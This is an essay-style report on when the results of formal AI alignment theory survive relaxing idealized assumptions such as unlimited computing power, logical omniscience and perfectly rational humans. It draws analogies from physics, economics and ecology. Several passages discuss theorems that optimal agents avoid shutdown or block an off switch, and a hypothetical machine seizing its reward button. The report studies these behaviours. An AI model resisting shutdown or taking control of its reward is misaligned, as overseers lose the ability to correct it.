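# Simplifying assumptions in formal alignment theory: when results survive without them

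## What formal alignment theory studies and what it assumes

Formal alignment theory is the part of AI safety research that uses mathematics to study whether an artificial agent will do what people want. Researchers define an agent and its situation, state their assumptions, and prove what follows. For example, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves that a robot never gains by blocking its off switch if it is unsure what a human wants and its only aim is to serve those wants. The proof assumes that the human is perfectly rational, meaning that she always recognizes whether the robot's planned action would help or harm her and chooses accordingly. She therefore presses the switch only when the action would be bad for her, so the robot loses nothing by stopping. No real person is this rational, and the paper itself calls the assumption strong and in many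 situations untenable.

An idealization is an assumption that researchers know is false of real systems but make anyway so that they can state or solve a problem. Most theorems in formal alignment theory rely on at least one. To relax an assumption is to replace it with a weaker or more realistic one and ask whether the result still follows.

### What alignment is

Researchers define alignment in different ways. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective, which is what people care about, and the proxy, which is the measurable stand-in that a learning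 system optimizes. This definition does not require superintelligence. A cow detector whose training images show cows only in grassy fields has the problem if it relies on the grass.

Other authors treat misalignment as a property of an agent's goals or of its behaviour. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows how much the definition matters. If any undesirable goal counts as misalignment, then a system that values people drinking green tea slightly too much is misaligned, and an argument that misaligned systems are likely gives little reason to expect a catastrophe.

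Soares and Fallenstein argue for theory on the grounds that even extensive testing is not enough where mistakes could put lives at risk. They say designers should also know exactly what problem the system is meant to solve and why it should be expected to solve it. Much of the resulting work involves no experiments. *Agent foundations*, an essay by someone who does this work, describes reading mathematics books, pacing about, and trying to formulate and prove theorems, with no relevant experiment to run.

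### Definitions, assumptions, theorem

The paper by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua has the usual structure of a formal result, and its motivating case is a self-driving car. A natural proxy for good driving is imitation, which scores a model by how well it predicts what human drivers do. Suppose model A predicts better than model B on wide roads but worse in emergencies. Because emergencies are rare, they barely affect the average score, so A scores higher even though it is far more dangerous.

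Their definitions are designed to prevent this by replacing the single score with a large population of separate requirements, each with its own measure of loss, range of situations, and threshold for acceptable loss. Once a model meets the requirement for ordinary driving, further improvement there doesn't count, so it cannot offset failures in emergencies. For each requirement, the model's penalty is the square of the amount by which its loss exceeds the threshold, or zero if it meets the requirement. The "mis-alignment gap" is the average penalty over the whole population of requirements minus the average over those in the training set. A large positive gap means that success in training overstated success in general.

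The analysis assumes that every loss and threshold lies between 0 and 1, and that the evaluators fix the model before they test it. It also assumes that they can draw fresh requirements independently at random from the population, and fresh examples for each requirement.

The theorem gives an amount of testing that is enough to estimate the gap to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Evaluators can use 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² fresh requirements and 1/ε examples for each, both rounded up, plus the same total number of examples for the training side. For an error of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, that comes to 3,506 fresh requirements and 70,120 examples in all. The result holds for any model, however large or opaque.

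The argument depends almost entirely on the random draw. The draw presupposes a population of requirements that together capture what people intend, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call choosing those requirements an open challenge. A small gap also does not mean the model is aligned, since a model that fails equally badly inside and outside its training set has a gap of zero.

### Agents, policies and expected utility

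The field's theorems share a small vocabulary, and one example can illustrate all of it. An agent is anything that chooses actions. Its environment is whatever it acts on and receives observations from. In our example, the agent is a robot that must bring a box from a warehouse's loading dock to a shelf. The environment is the warehouse, which has a long aisle and a short one that is sometimes blocked.

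A reward is a number that the designers attach to what happens at each step. The robot gets 10 for delivering by the short aisle when it is clear, 2 if it finds that aisle blocked and has to go back, and 5 for taking the long aisle, whether or not the short one is clear. Utility is the score of a whole course of events. For one delivery, it equals the reward. Over many deliveries, theorists commonly add up the rewards. They often discount them too, multiplying each successive reward by a further factor below 1 so that earlier rewards count for more.

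The robot does not know whether the short aisle is blocked. Its prior is the probability it gives each possibility before it looks, say one half each. The expected utility of an action is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. For the short aisle that is ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6, compared with 5 for the long one.

Now suppose there is a warning light at the entrance, which is on 80 percent of the time when the aisle is blocked and 20 percent when it is clear. The rule for learning from the light is Bayesian updating, which multiplies the prior of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the light is on, "blocked" gets ½ × 0.8 = 0.4 and "clear" gets ½ × 0.2 = 0.1, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2. The expected utility of the short aisle drops to 3.6, so the long one is now better. If the light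 is off, the same calculation gives the short aisle an expected utility of 8.4.

A policy is a rule that fixes an action for every observation. This robot has four to choose from.

| Light on | Light off | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| short aisle | short aisle | 6.0 |
| long aisle | long aisle | 5.0 |
| short aisle | long aisle | 4.3 |
| long aisle | short aisle | 6.7 |

The last is the optimal policy, the available rule with the highest expected utility. It still goes wrong one time in five, when the light is wrong. It is also optimal only for the rewards the designers wrote down. If they forgot to count the people the robot might run over in the short aisle, the policy is still optimal for those rewards, but the robot is misaligned.

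### The recurring idealizations

Four policies are easy to compare, but a robot that plans a hundred left-or-right turns ahead has about 10³⁰ routes. A machine that checked a billion billion of them every second would need some forty thousand years to check them all. Theorists often avoid this problem by assuming unlimited computing power. Unbounded analysis is the study of programs that could run only with physically impossible amounts of computing power, whereas a bounded agent has limited time, memory or proof length. Assuming unlimited computing power lets theorists prove that a best general-purpose agent exists in principle. That agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable model of a planner. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI across all computable environments when simpler ones count for more,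 although AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment.

Logical omniscience is the assumption that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces the discussion of it to a 1962 book by the logician Jaakko Hintikka. If such an agent knew the rules of chess, it would know the best move in every position. Bayesian updating requires the same ability, because the agent must know what probability each hypothesis gives to what it observes, and for a complicated hypothesis that can take a very long calculation. If theorists assume this ability, they can prove that Solomonoff induction, the prediction method inside AIXI, makes the fewest mistakes on average over all computable environments.

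The Cartesian boundary is the assumption that an agent sits outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. The robot in the warehouse example chose between aisles this way, as if it stood outside the building. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the assumption with a man named Alexei playing a video game. Alexei sees only the screen, touches only the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. If he has finitely many actions, a best one provably exists, because the game is a function from button presses to results and he needs only the input with the best output. The paper's other character, Emmy, is an embedded agent, a physical part of the world she reasons about and acts on. She is smaller than that world and cannot store an exact model of it. She therefore loses realizability, the assumption that the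 true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers, and Demski and Garrabrant note that a number of theoretical guarantees are lost as a result.

Exact determinism means that a program always gives the same output for the same input. This assumption matters most when an agent interacts with a copy of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Two identical deterministic programs with identical inputs provably make the same choice, so neither can betray a copy that cooperates. The proof fails if either program includes even one random step.

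The off-switch theorem assumes a rational and fully informed human. She knows what the robot's action is worth to her and stops it exactly when that worth is negative, so the robot can treat her decision as reliable evidence about its own mistakes.

Many theorems concern agents that follow an optimal policy. Thorstad describes the best-known example, a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It shows that under most ways of assigning rewards to the states of an environment, in a precise sense of "most", actions that keep more options open tend to be optimal. Being shut down closes off nearly all options, so optimal agents would tend to avoid it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) starts instead from Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality. An agent generally cannot compute the best policy over all possible futures, so it has to produce a course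 of action that looks adequate given its understanding and resources. Part of its task is deciding how much effort to put into the decision.

### When an assumption removes what mattered

Soares and Fallenstein retell a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, to build an oscillator. The algorithm turned the circuit board's printed tracks into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein use the story to argue that good behaviour in tests is not enough. The story is an equally good argument against careless theory, because a theorem about the simulated board, though correct, would have been about a board on which no radio was possible.

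Impossibility proofs can also depend on simplifying assumptions. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) derives limits on any method for certifying agents as safe, then acknowledges that the results up to that point rely on some unbounded resource, mostly time. Real systems are finite, so whether the limits apply to them depends on which resources are bounded. When the danger lies in what a program does rather than how its code is written, capping the agent's resources does not remove the limits, because a guardrail must still recognize every program that behaves like the dangerous one. Capping the memory and computation of the dangerous programs themselves makes this recognition problem decidable, meaning that some procedure always answers it correctly.

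Better proofs will not settle such matters, because even a formally checked proof shows only that its conclusion follows from its premises, not that the premises are true of any machine. In October, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 478* that AI agents at the safety startup Resolution had translated a major theorem of geometry, the resolution of singularities, into the proof-checking language Lean. The work took about a week and cost an estimated $135,000. As proofs get cheaper, more of the difficulty lies in choosing and judging the assumptions.

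Researchers in the field are aware of this. In *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, Conitzer asks whether researchers move a bit too easily between theories of abstract superintelligence and today's language models. Roth's graduate course *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, taught in autumn 2026, includes "assumption audits" among its topics, alongside the off-switch game and debate between AI systems. Thorstad accepts the theorems of Turner and colleagues as mathematics but denies that they support the conclusion people have drawn from them about human disempowerment.

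A false assumption does not by itself discredit a theorem. Some conclusions still hold without the assumption first used to prove them, some hold in a modified form, and others held only because the assumption excluded the feature of real systems that mattered. This report examines how researchers have told these cases apart.

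## Kinds of simplification, and what it means for a result to survive

Some of the most useful distinctions come from an older debate in economics about false assumptions. Milton Friedman defended unrealistic models and held that the more significant a theory is, the more unrealistic its assumptions are. Musgrave (1981), in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, replied that Friedman had failed to separate three types of assumption. A negligibility assumption is the claim that a factor's effect is too small to matter for the question at hand. A domain assumption specifies where a theory applies. A heuristic assumption simplifies an early stage of developing a theory, and the theorist expects to drop it later.

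A physicist who writes "assume no air resistance" could mean any of three things. The effect of the air may be too small to notice, as when a steel ball falls off a table. The theory may cover only motion in a vacuum. Or the physicist may be postponing a difficulty, as a textbook does when it leaves air resistance for a later chapter. A critic has to know which the physicist means, because the right objection differs. It might be that the effect is large, that the case at hand lies outside the theory's domain, or that the postponed difficulty was never addressed.

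### The same assumption in two domains

An assumption can be negligible in one range and badly wrong in another, as the pendulum shows. The force that pulls a pendulum back towards the vertical is proportional to the sine of its angle θ, which makes the exact equation of motion hard to solve. Physicists therefore often replace sin θ with θ, measured in radians. The simplified equation is easy to solve and gives a period, the time for one full swing back and forth, of 2π√(L/g), where L is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. This formula does not include the angle, so it gives wide and narrow swings the same period. Real pendulums do not keep this constant period, as Wayne notes in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*.

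Without the simplification, the period is the simple formula's value multiplied by 1 + θ₀²/16 + 11θ₀⁴/3072 + …, where θ₀ is the pendulum's widest angle from the vertical. For a pendulum one metre long, the simple formula gives 2.006 seconds.

| Widest angle | True period | Excess over the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 2.007 s | 0.05% |
| 20° | 2.021 s | 0.8% |
| 45° | 2.086 s | 4% |
| 90° | 2.368 s | 18% |

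Whether 0.8 percent is negligible depends on what the pendulum is for. Someone timing a single swing with a stopwatch would not notice it, but a clock whose pendulum swings to 20 degrees would lose about eleven minutes a day if its maker used the formula to set the pendulum's length. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, make the same point about sin θ = θ in astronomy, where an error of a thousandth of an arcsecond is too large for the most refined measurements. They add that the standard is not arbitrary even though it depends on the purpose, because the world and our instruments determine which errors show up.

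Whether a simplifying assumption is harmless can depend on the question being asked. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, describes how the founders of population genetics assumed a constant environment, though they knew that environments vary. They wanted to know whether weak natural selection could account for evolution. If the strength of selection varies between 0.001 and 0.01, its effect will lie between the effects of those two constant values, so the variation did not matter for their question. Later biologists asked how species adapt to variable environments, and for them the same assumption left out the variation they wanted to study.

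### Assumptions made because the problem is too hard

Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, replaces Musgrave's heuristic type with the tractability assumption, which researchers make because they cannot solve a problem without it, or cannot solve it efficiently. The main example is the economist Robert Solow's 1957 method for measuring productivity growth. Solow took the growth of output, subtracted the growth of labour and capital, each weighted by its share of costs, and counted the remainder as productivity growth. The weights depend on marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, which economists generally cannot observe. Solow therefore assumed perfect competition, under which price equals marginal cost, and used prices instead.

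Productivity measured in this way rose in booms and fell in recessions. In the 1980s Robert Hall dropped the assumption of perfect competition and argued that the pattern was at least partly an artefact. Suppose prices are 25 percent above marginal cost and labour receives 60 percent of income. If labour grows 4 percentage points faster than capital during a boom, Solow's formula shows 0.25 × 0.6 × 4 = 0.6 points of productivity growth that never happened. If labour grows 4 points slower than capital during a recession, the formula shows a false fall of the same size.

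To get this far, Hall needed a new assumption, that productivity growth does not follow the business cycle. Hall thought any such link was negligible. Economists who believe that changes in productivity cause booms and recessions would disagree, and for them it could only be a tractability assumption. Werner Roeger later found a method that did not need it. Hindriks (2006), in *Tractability assumptions and the Musgrave-Maki typology*, therefore separates an assumption from the reason for making it. This distinction matters for alignment theory because a paper may state its assumptions exactly and still leave unclear why anyone should accept them. Needing an assumption to solve a problem is no evidence that the assumption has a small effect.

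*Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg, 2007) sorts idealizations by the modeller's aim. In Galilean idealization, scientists distort a system to make it tractable and intend to remove the distortions as their methods improve. In minimalist idealization, they keep only the factors that make a difference to the phenomenon and permanently leave out the rest, which would obscure the explanation. In multiple-models idealization, they build several incompatible models with different distortions, since no single one serves every purpose. The right defence of an idealization depends on this aim. Someone who defends AIXI as a Galilean idealization should be able to say how later work might reduce its computing needs, while someone who defends it as a minimal model needs a reason to think that limits on computing do not affect the behaviour in question.

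Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, criticize philosophers for treating the removal of a distortion as idealization in reverse. Scientists can seldom just restore what was left out, because they often start with a simple model and never had the full description. Luo and Chua accept this, but argue that checking a simplified model requires only a comparison with something more realistic, which may contain idealizations of its own. Relaxing an assumption means making this more modest comparison. For example, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom ignored relativity. Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity and recovered Bohr's version as the limit for slow electrons, while still treating the proton as if it had no internal structure.

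### Agreement between false models

Physicists can often estimate the effect of an idealization from a well-tested background theory. Ecologists and alignment theorists usually have no such theory. Levins argued that a biologist cannot maximize generality, realism and precision at once. A faithful model of an ecosystem might need a hundred simultaneous equations with hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Levins proposed instead treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but make different simplifications. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and he called a result a "robust theorem" if all the models lead to similar results.

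*Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg, 2005) uses the example of the simplest model of predators and prey. The prey multiply at rate r, and predators catch them at rate a. The predators turn each catch into b new predators and die at rate m. Averaged over time, there are r/a predators and m/(ab) prey. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so it leaves fewer predators but more prey, a result ecologists call the Volterra principle.

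With r = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, there are on average 100 predators and 500 prey. If the pesticide changes r to 0.8 and m to 0.7, the averages become 80 and 700. This model assumes that prey never run short of food or space. If their habitat can instead support at most 2,000 prey, the averages are 75 predators and 500 prey without the pesticide, and 52 and 700 with it. The principle still holds, but the model no longer predicts that the two populations will rise and fall in regular cycles forever. Weisberg reports that the principle also holds when there is a limit to how much each predator can eat.

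Levins gives an example of a theorem that is not robust. The standard equation for a population growing towards a ceiling implies that species with a higher growth rate have smaller average populations, because a high rate also speeds up the crash when the population is above its ceiling. The result can reverse if outside predators remove a fixed fraction of the population. With a constant ceiling of 1,000 and a removal rate of 0.1, a growth rate of 0.2 gives a steady population of 500, and a growth rate of 0.5 gives 800.

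Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement between models is not evidence about the world. Whatever the models all imply is true if at least one of them is true, but it may be false if they are all false or if nobody knows whether any is true. Idealized models are all false in some respect, so the method seems to fail in the cases where scientists want to use it.

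Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that their criticism treats each model as a single block. The models share a core, C, and combine it with simplifying assumptions that vary from model to model (V₁, V₂ and so on). If C and V₁ imply a result, and C and V₂ imply it too, then the result follows from C whenever V₁ or V₂ is true. If the varied assumptions cover every possibility, C alone implies the result. If they cover only a wide range, the conclusion is less certain but still useful.

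The reply does explain what a result depends on, but it does not establish that the core is true of anything, which Levins leaves to observation. It also covers only assumptions that someone has varied. Levins's first two models of how species adapt to uncertain environments both ignored genetics, so their agreement could not show whether genetics mattered. Levins added a third model that included genes. Similarly, no number of theorems about agents that maximize expected utility would test whether real agents do so.

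### When the model is an ideal

A pendulum formula describes how something behaves, but many models in alignment theory are normative, meaning that they concern how an agent ought to reason or choose. Bayesian updating is one such standard, and an agent's failure to meet it does not show that the standard is wrong. It does not follow that real agents should simply come as close to the standard as they can.

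The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 why this does not follow. Under their theorem of the second best, if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for an optimal outcome, meeting the others is generally no longer the best available policy. A standard example is a monopoly that pollutes. Monopolies produce too little and polluters too much, so breaking up the monopoly may fix one fault but make the overall outcome worse.

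The same problem can arise for the warehouse robot. Suppose it still believes that the warning light is right 80 percent of the time, but the sensor has broken and the light now comes on at random half the time. An ideal reasoner would have accurate beliefs about the light and would also update on what it sees. A robot that fails both conditions ignores the light, always takes the short aisle and averages 6. A robot that updates correctly on its false belief meets one of the conditions but does worse, because it takes the long aisle whenever the light is on and averages ½ × 5 + ½ × 6 = 5.5.

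The philosopher Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) that approximating ideal rationality can still be worthwhile, provided that one measures closeness suitably and approaches the ideal in the right way. Her ideal is coherence, which requires degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability. An agent that gives a probability of 0.8 to rain and 0.6 to no rain is incoherent, because the two should sum to 1. If it treats these numbers as fair prices for bets that pay 1, it will spend 1.40 on two bets, win exactly one, and lose 0.40 whatever the weather. Lowering the numbers to 0.7 and 0.5 halves the certain loss.

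The change also makes the agent more accurate whether or not it rains. One can score inaccuracy by adding the squared distances between the agent's probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the outcome that happens and 0 for the other. The score falls from 0.40 to 0.34 if it rains, and from 0.80 to 0.74 if it doesn't. But the agent could also have become perfectly coherent by cutting its probability of rain to 0.4 and leaving its probability of no rain at 0.6. If it then rained, its score would be 0.72, worse than the 0.40 it would have had by staying incoherent.

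This answers the worry about second best for coherence, if the agent moves towards it by a suitable path. It does not help the robot, whose problem is that one of its beliefs is false, even though its beliefs may be entirely coherent. Designers who aim for an ideal reasoner therefore need a separate argument that getting partway there is an improvement. Theorists also use ideal reasoners to predict how advanced AI systems will behave, and they then need to know how large the error is, as the physicist does with the pendulum.

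### Five outcomes

When researchers relax an assumption, the most informative outcome is that the result still holds with a stated error. For the pendulum formula, the series gives the error at every angle, so anyone can decide whether it is small enough for their purpose.

Other results hold only in the limit, or only for large enough parameters. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. The van der Waals equation adds one constant for their attraction and another for their volume, and it becomes the ideal gas law as both constants go to zero. Luo and Chua explain that this is why the simpler law works at low pressure and high temperature. But a limit on its own can be much less useful than an error bound, because a proof that something happens for all sufficiently large computers might apply only to computers larger than the solar system.

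A result can also hold under a substitute assumption. The first exact descriptions of black holes in general relativity assumed perfect symmetry, and they contained singularities, where gravity becomes infinitely strong. For a long time physicists suspected that the symmetry had produced the singularities. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then proved theorems without assuming symmetry. They assumed instead, among other conditions, that energy density is never negative and that gravity has become strong enough to trap light within a region. They also defined a singularity differently, as a path through spacetime that ends and cannot be extended. Luo and Chua count this as the same idea in a new form, though in such cases one can always ask whether the new theorem is still about the old subject.

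Some results fail or reverse, and a small departure from the ideal can be enough. Levins's reply to Orzack and Sober compares a population that grows at a constant rate with one whose growth slows slightly as it becomes crowded. The first grows forever, while the second, with a growth rate of 0.1 and a crowding coefficient of only one millionth, levels off at 100,000. The two models nearly agree in the short run, but even the slightest crowding effect changes the long-run result.

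The remaining outcome is that nobody has tested the assumption. This differs from both failure and survival, although a theorem that people have cited for many years can easily seem to have passed a test.

### Ways of finding out

A proof with explicit bounds gives the strongest evidence, because it covers every case within a stated range. But it is still a proof about a model, and it relaxes only the assumptions it addresses. A counterexample is often easier to find and is enough to refute a general claim, but it does not show how common the failure is. If a theorem fails only in one contrived environment, a slightly narrower version may be as useful as the original.

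A second model can help when no one knows how to derive an error bound, as with the Volterra principle. The choice of models matters more than their number. Fuller (2025) separates a model's realistic assumptions, which he calls substantial, from the unrealistic Galilean and tractability assumptions. The unrealistic ones are the natural candidates to vary in a robustness test.

Experiments test the conclusion directly. Physicists initially accepted Bohr's model of the atom largely because its prediction of the Rydberg constant, which fixes the wavelengths of light from hydrogen, was close to existing measurements, but they later abandoned the model. A successful prediction supports using a model for that kind of prediction, but may leave its assumptions as doubtful as before.

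Expert judgement is the weakest of these tests when used alone, but the other tests usually depend on it too. Weisberg notes that theorists sometimes have to rely on judgement and experience to decide whether two models share the same underlying structure. In the dispute about productivity, Hall acknowledged that the evidence fitted two very different views and that the choice between them had to rest mainly on prior beliefs.

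### Guarantees, impossibility proofs and warnings

How much a false premise matters depends on what people wanted the theorem for.

When an assumption behind a safety guarantee fails, the system may still be safe, but the proof no longer gives a reason to think so, and people may already have deployed the system because of the proof. Guarantees are also unusually sensitive to small errors. If a relaxed version of a theorem allows one harmful choice per million decisions, a widely used system that makes ten million decisions a day will make about ten harmful choices daily.

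If an impossibility proof has a false premise, the task may still be possible. It matters whether the proof idealizes the checker or the programs being checked. If even a checker with unlimited computing power cannot certify every program in some class, a real checker cannot do so either, because it has less power. But a proof that assumes the programs have unlimited memory may not apply to real ones, since capping their memory can make the problem decidable, though not necessarily practical. A program with only 1,000 bits of memory can be in about 10³⁰¹ different states, far too many for any machine to examine one by one.

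If a warning of danger has a false premise, people lose one reason to expect harm, but the harm might still come about in another way. A proof that perfectly optimal agents resist being shut down does not directly apply to agents that are less than optimal. It would be a mistake to cite the proof as if it covered them, or to conclude that they accept shutdown. How much support a warning needs depends partly on the proposed response. An easy precaution may be sensible even if the argument for it is probably wrong, but a ban on a useful technology needs a stronger case.

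## The argument for assuming unlimited computing power first

Theorists who assume unlimited computing power often say that the mathematics is too hard without it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its director in 2015, argued more ambitiously that alignment researchers should begin with programs nobody could ever run, because trying to write one reveals what they do not yet understand.

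Soares (2015) explains in *MIRI's Approach* that the institute's researchers looked for problems by asking what they would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler, for instance if they had vast computing power and only had to give the machine a very simple goal. They kept the problems that they could start on immediately, that ordinary AI research would neglect, and that nobody could safely leave to a machine.

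The argument has three premises. If nobody can solve a problem with unlimited computing power, nobody can solve it with less. If researchers cannot write even an impractical program for a task, they are confused about what the task involves. The concepts that clear up this confusion will carry over to practical systems.

### Chess before and after Shannon

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a machine that appeared to play chess. He argued, correctly, that a person was inside, and also that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, but a chess player's next move does not follow necessarily from the position on the board, and the opponent could upset any plan.

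Poe had missed a method that Claude Shannon described in his 1950 paper on computer chess. A program can list every legal move, every reply to each of them, and so on until every line of play has ended. The list is finite because a game ends in a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The program labels each final position as a win, loss or draw and then works backwards, picking the move with the best label on its own turns and assuming that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program. Once the labels reach the current position, the program has a perfect move. Every step is as mechanical as Poe required, and the opponent's freedom makes no difference because the program has covered every choice.

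Nobody can run this program. Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. So he also described a practical version, which looks a few moves ahead and judges the resulting positions by counting pieces. No computer beat the world champion until 1997, when Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, and getting there took several new ideas.

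One of these, alpha-beta pruning, skips moves that cannot affect the decision. Suppose the program has found a move that guarantees a draw and is now examining another. If it finds a winning reply for the opponent, it can ignore the remaining replies to that move. With 35 legal moves in each position, looking eight turns ahead means examining about 2.25 trillion final positions. Pruning can reduce that to about 3 million if the program tries the best moves first, and the chosen move is just as good.

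Yudkowsky concludes that someone with a solution that assumes unlimited computing power may be 47 years away from a practical one. But someone who understood chess only as well as Poe did was not ready to write a practical program.

### The diamond program

Soares gives an example of a task for which nobody has the equivalent of Shannon's program. The task is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, using a hypothetical computer the size of Jupiter that is connected to robotic factories and laboratories. Diamond here means carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms.

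Brute force could solve a task in which an indestructible box displays a picture and questions about it, then scores the answers. A program could treat every possible computer program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box. It would discard the hypotheses that contradict its observations, give more weight to the shorter ones, and choose the answers that the remaining hypotheses predict will score best. This is a limited version of AIXI. It never has to examine how a hypothesis works inside, because it needs only a predicted score from each one.

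The diamond program has no score to read, so it has to count the carbon atoms in its hypotheses about the world. Each hypothesis is an arbitrary program with nothing in it labelled "carbon". Even if a hypothesis had such a label, the diamond program might later discover that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Its new model of the world would then contain only particles, and it would need a rule for deciding which arrangements of particles count as carbon.

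Adding a score would not solve the problem. If an engineer presses a reward button whenever the machine makes diamond, the plan with the highest predicted score is probably to seize the button. The box in the picture task has to be indestructible for the same reason.

### How an unbounded solution can mislead

Yudkowsky warns that theorists can simplify away the thing that confused them. His example is an agent that designs its own successor and wants it to keep the same goals. Researchers call this the tiling problem, because the pattern should repeat from one agent to the next. Unlimited computing power makes the problem easy, because the agent can simulate the successor exactly, work out all the consequences of its behaviour, and approve it if they are good.

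To simulate its successor exactly, however, an agent must be larger than the successor. Suppose an agent has 1,000 units of memory and needs 10 of them to run the simulation. It can approve a successor with at most 990 units, which can approve one with at most 980, and after about a hundred generations no memory is left for another successor. People who worry about self-improving AI want to know about successors that are more capable than their designers, and this approach excludes them.

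Yudkowsky turns the complaint into a new requirement that the agent be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what it will do. In the next model, the agent knows the rules of its environment and searches without limit for a proof that the successor will behave well. This is still wildly unrealistic, but it isn't trivial, because researchers did not know how to design such an agent even on paper. Part of the obstacle was Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Yudkowsky accepts that the idealization may have added this obstacle by having the agent use formal logic, and that agents that reason with probabilities might not face it.

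Theorists can also hide the confusing part in a symbol. AIXI calculates as if its actions can't damage its own hardware, but a real robot could drop an anvil on its own head. A theorist might try to fix this by defining the value of an action as its expected reward plus R, where R is the value of the action's effects on the agent's own hardware. But nobody has explained how to calculate R, so there is still no program. Someone in 1900 could have produced an equally empty theory of chess by writing G for the ideal goodness of a move.

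In both cases, Yudkowsky says, one warning sign is that the paper was very easy to write. This is useful advice but a weak test, because deciding whether a simplification has removed the hard part takes judgement, and usually the people who made the simplification are the ones who decide.

### Whether more computing power can make a problem harder

In the discussion below Soares's essay, Jacob Cannell suggested that vast computing power might make the diamond problem harder. Soares replied that a program can always leave the extra power unused. His reply is logically correct, because any program that works on a small computer also works on a large one. A problem that no program can solve on a large computer therefore can't be solved on a small one either.

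Cannell answered that he meant the difficulty of finding the right idea. For example, a theorist who assumes unlimited computing power and wants to simulate an infinite universe will wonder how to compute all of it. Video games compute only what the player can see, so the amount of computation need not depend on the size of the world, but this theorist has no reason to think of that approach.

Another commenter applied the same point to the diamond program. A machine with unlimited power can keep a single model of the world at the most detailed level, which is why it has to work out what carbon corresponds to in that model. A machine with limited power has to keep several models and use the detailed ones only when the added precision is worth the extra computation. The problem doesn't arise in the same form for this machine, although its designers must still make sure that "carbon" in one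 model corresponds to the right particles in another. The commenter expected ordinary AI researchers to solve this, because no general-purpose AI could work otherwise. If that is right, Soares's main example is more informative about the assumption of unlimited power than about real machines.

The premise that a problem solvable with limited computing power is also solvable with unlimited power is false if everyone in the problem gets the extra power. Two strangers, for example, can exchange secret messages over an open line only because an eavesdropper cannot do certain calculations in a reasonable time. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could recover any key they agreed on.

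Something similar happens when agents reason about each other. If two agents have no limit on their computing time and each tries to simulate the other, neither ever finishes. If one has a thousand steps and the other a million, the more powerful agent can finish simulating the weaker one. Many alignment problems involve several agents, such as an AI system and the people or programs that supervise it. For these problems, the premise holds only if the solver alone gets the extra computing power, so a theorist needs to specify who gets it.

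A third commenter proposed assuming finite resources from the start and studying what happens as they grow. A theorem of this kind might show that a system of a certain design becomes less sure of its goals as it gains computing power, and so acts more cautiously until it has had more training. The theorem would also bound how quickly this happens, and it would apply to real machines at every stage.

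### Whether a missing program shows confusion

Soares defended the second premise with an example from the history of AI. The expert systems of the 1970s reasoned from databases of facts using many improvised rules. Their designers could have said that the world is too messy for anything better. Then Judea Pearl and others developed probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain facts depend on one another. These models replaced a class of improvised methods.

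Cannell disputed the history. He recalled that graphical models took over in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, while expert systems dominated robotics, computer vision and speech recognition for decades. Neural networks finally replaced expert systems in most areas, and their designers did not have to specify how the network should represent the world.

Soares also imagined asking a programmer from the future how to make a machine build models of the world at several levels. He expected a clear explanation, and asked whether Cannell instead expected the programmer to say it was just a big neural net trained for a long time. So far Cannell's side looks better, because today's language models can discuss diamonds, atoms and quarks and how they are related, and nobody had to write the algorithm Soares was asking for. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher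 who used to work at OpenAI, writes that AI companies have come much closer to general intelligence without learning anything fundamentally new about what intelligence is.

People built capable systems, then, without being able to write the program. That inability may still be a sign of confusion, and Soares worried mainly that people would build powerful systems they did not understand. Nobody can yet examine a large network, identify what it uses to represent the amount of diamond in the world, and guarantee that it will keep pursuing that quantity as it learns more physics. The premise is much more plausible as a claim about what it takes to make a system safe than about what it takes to build one.

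### Whether the concepts carry over

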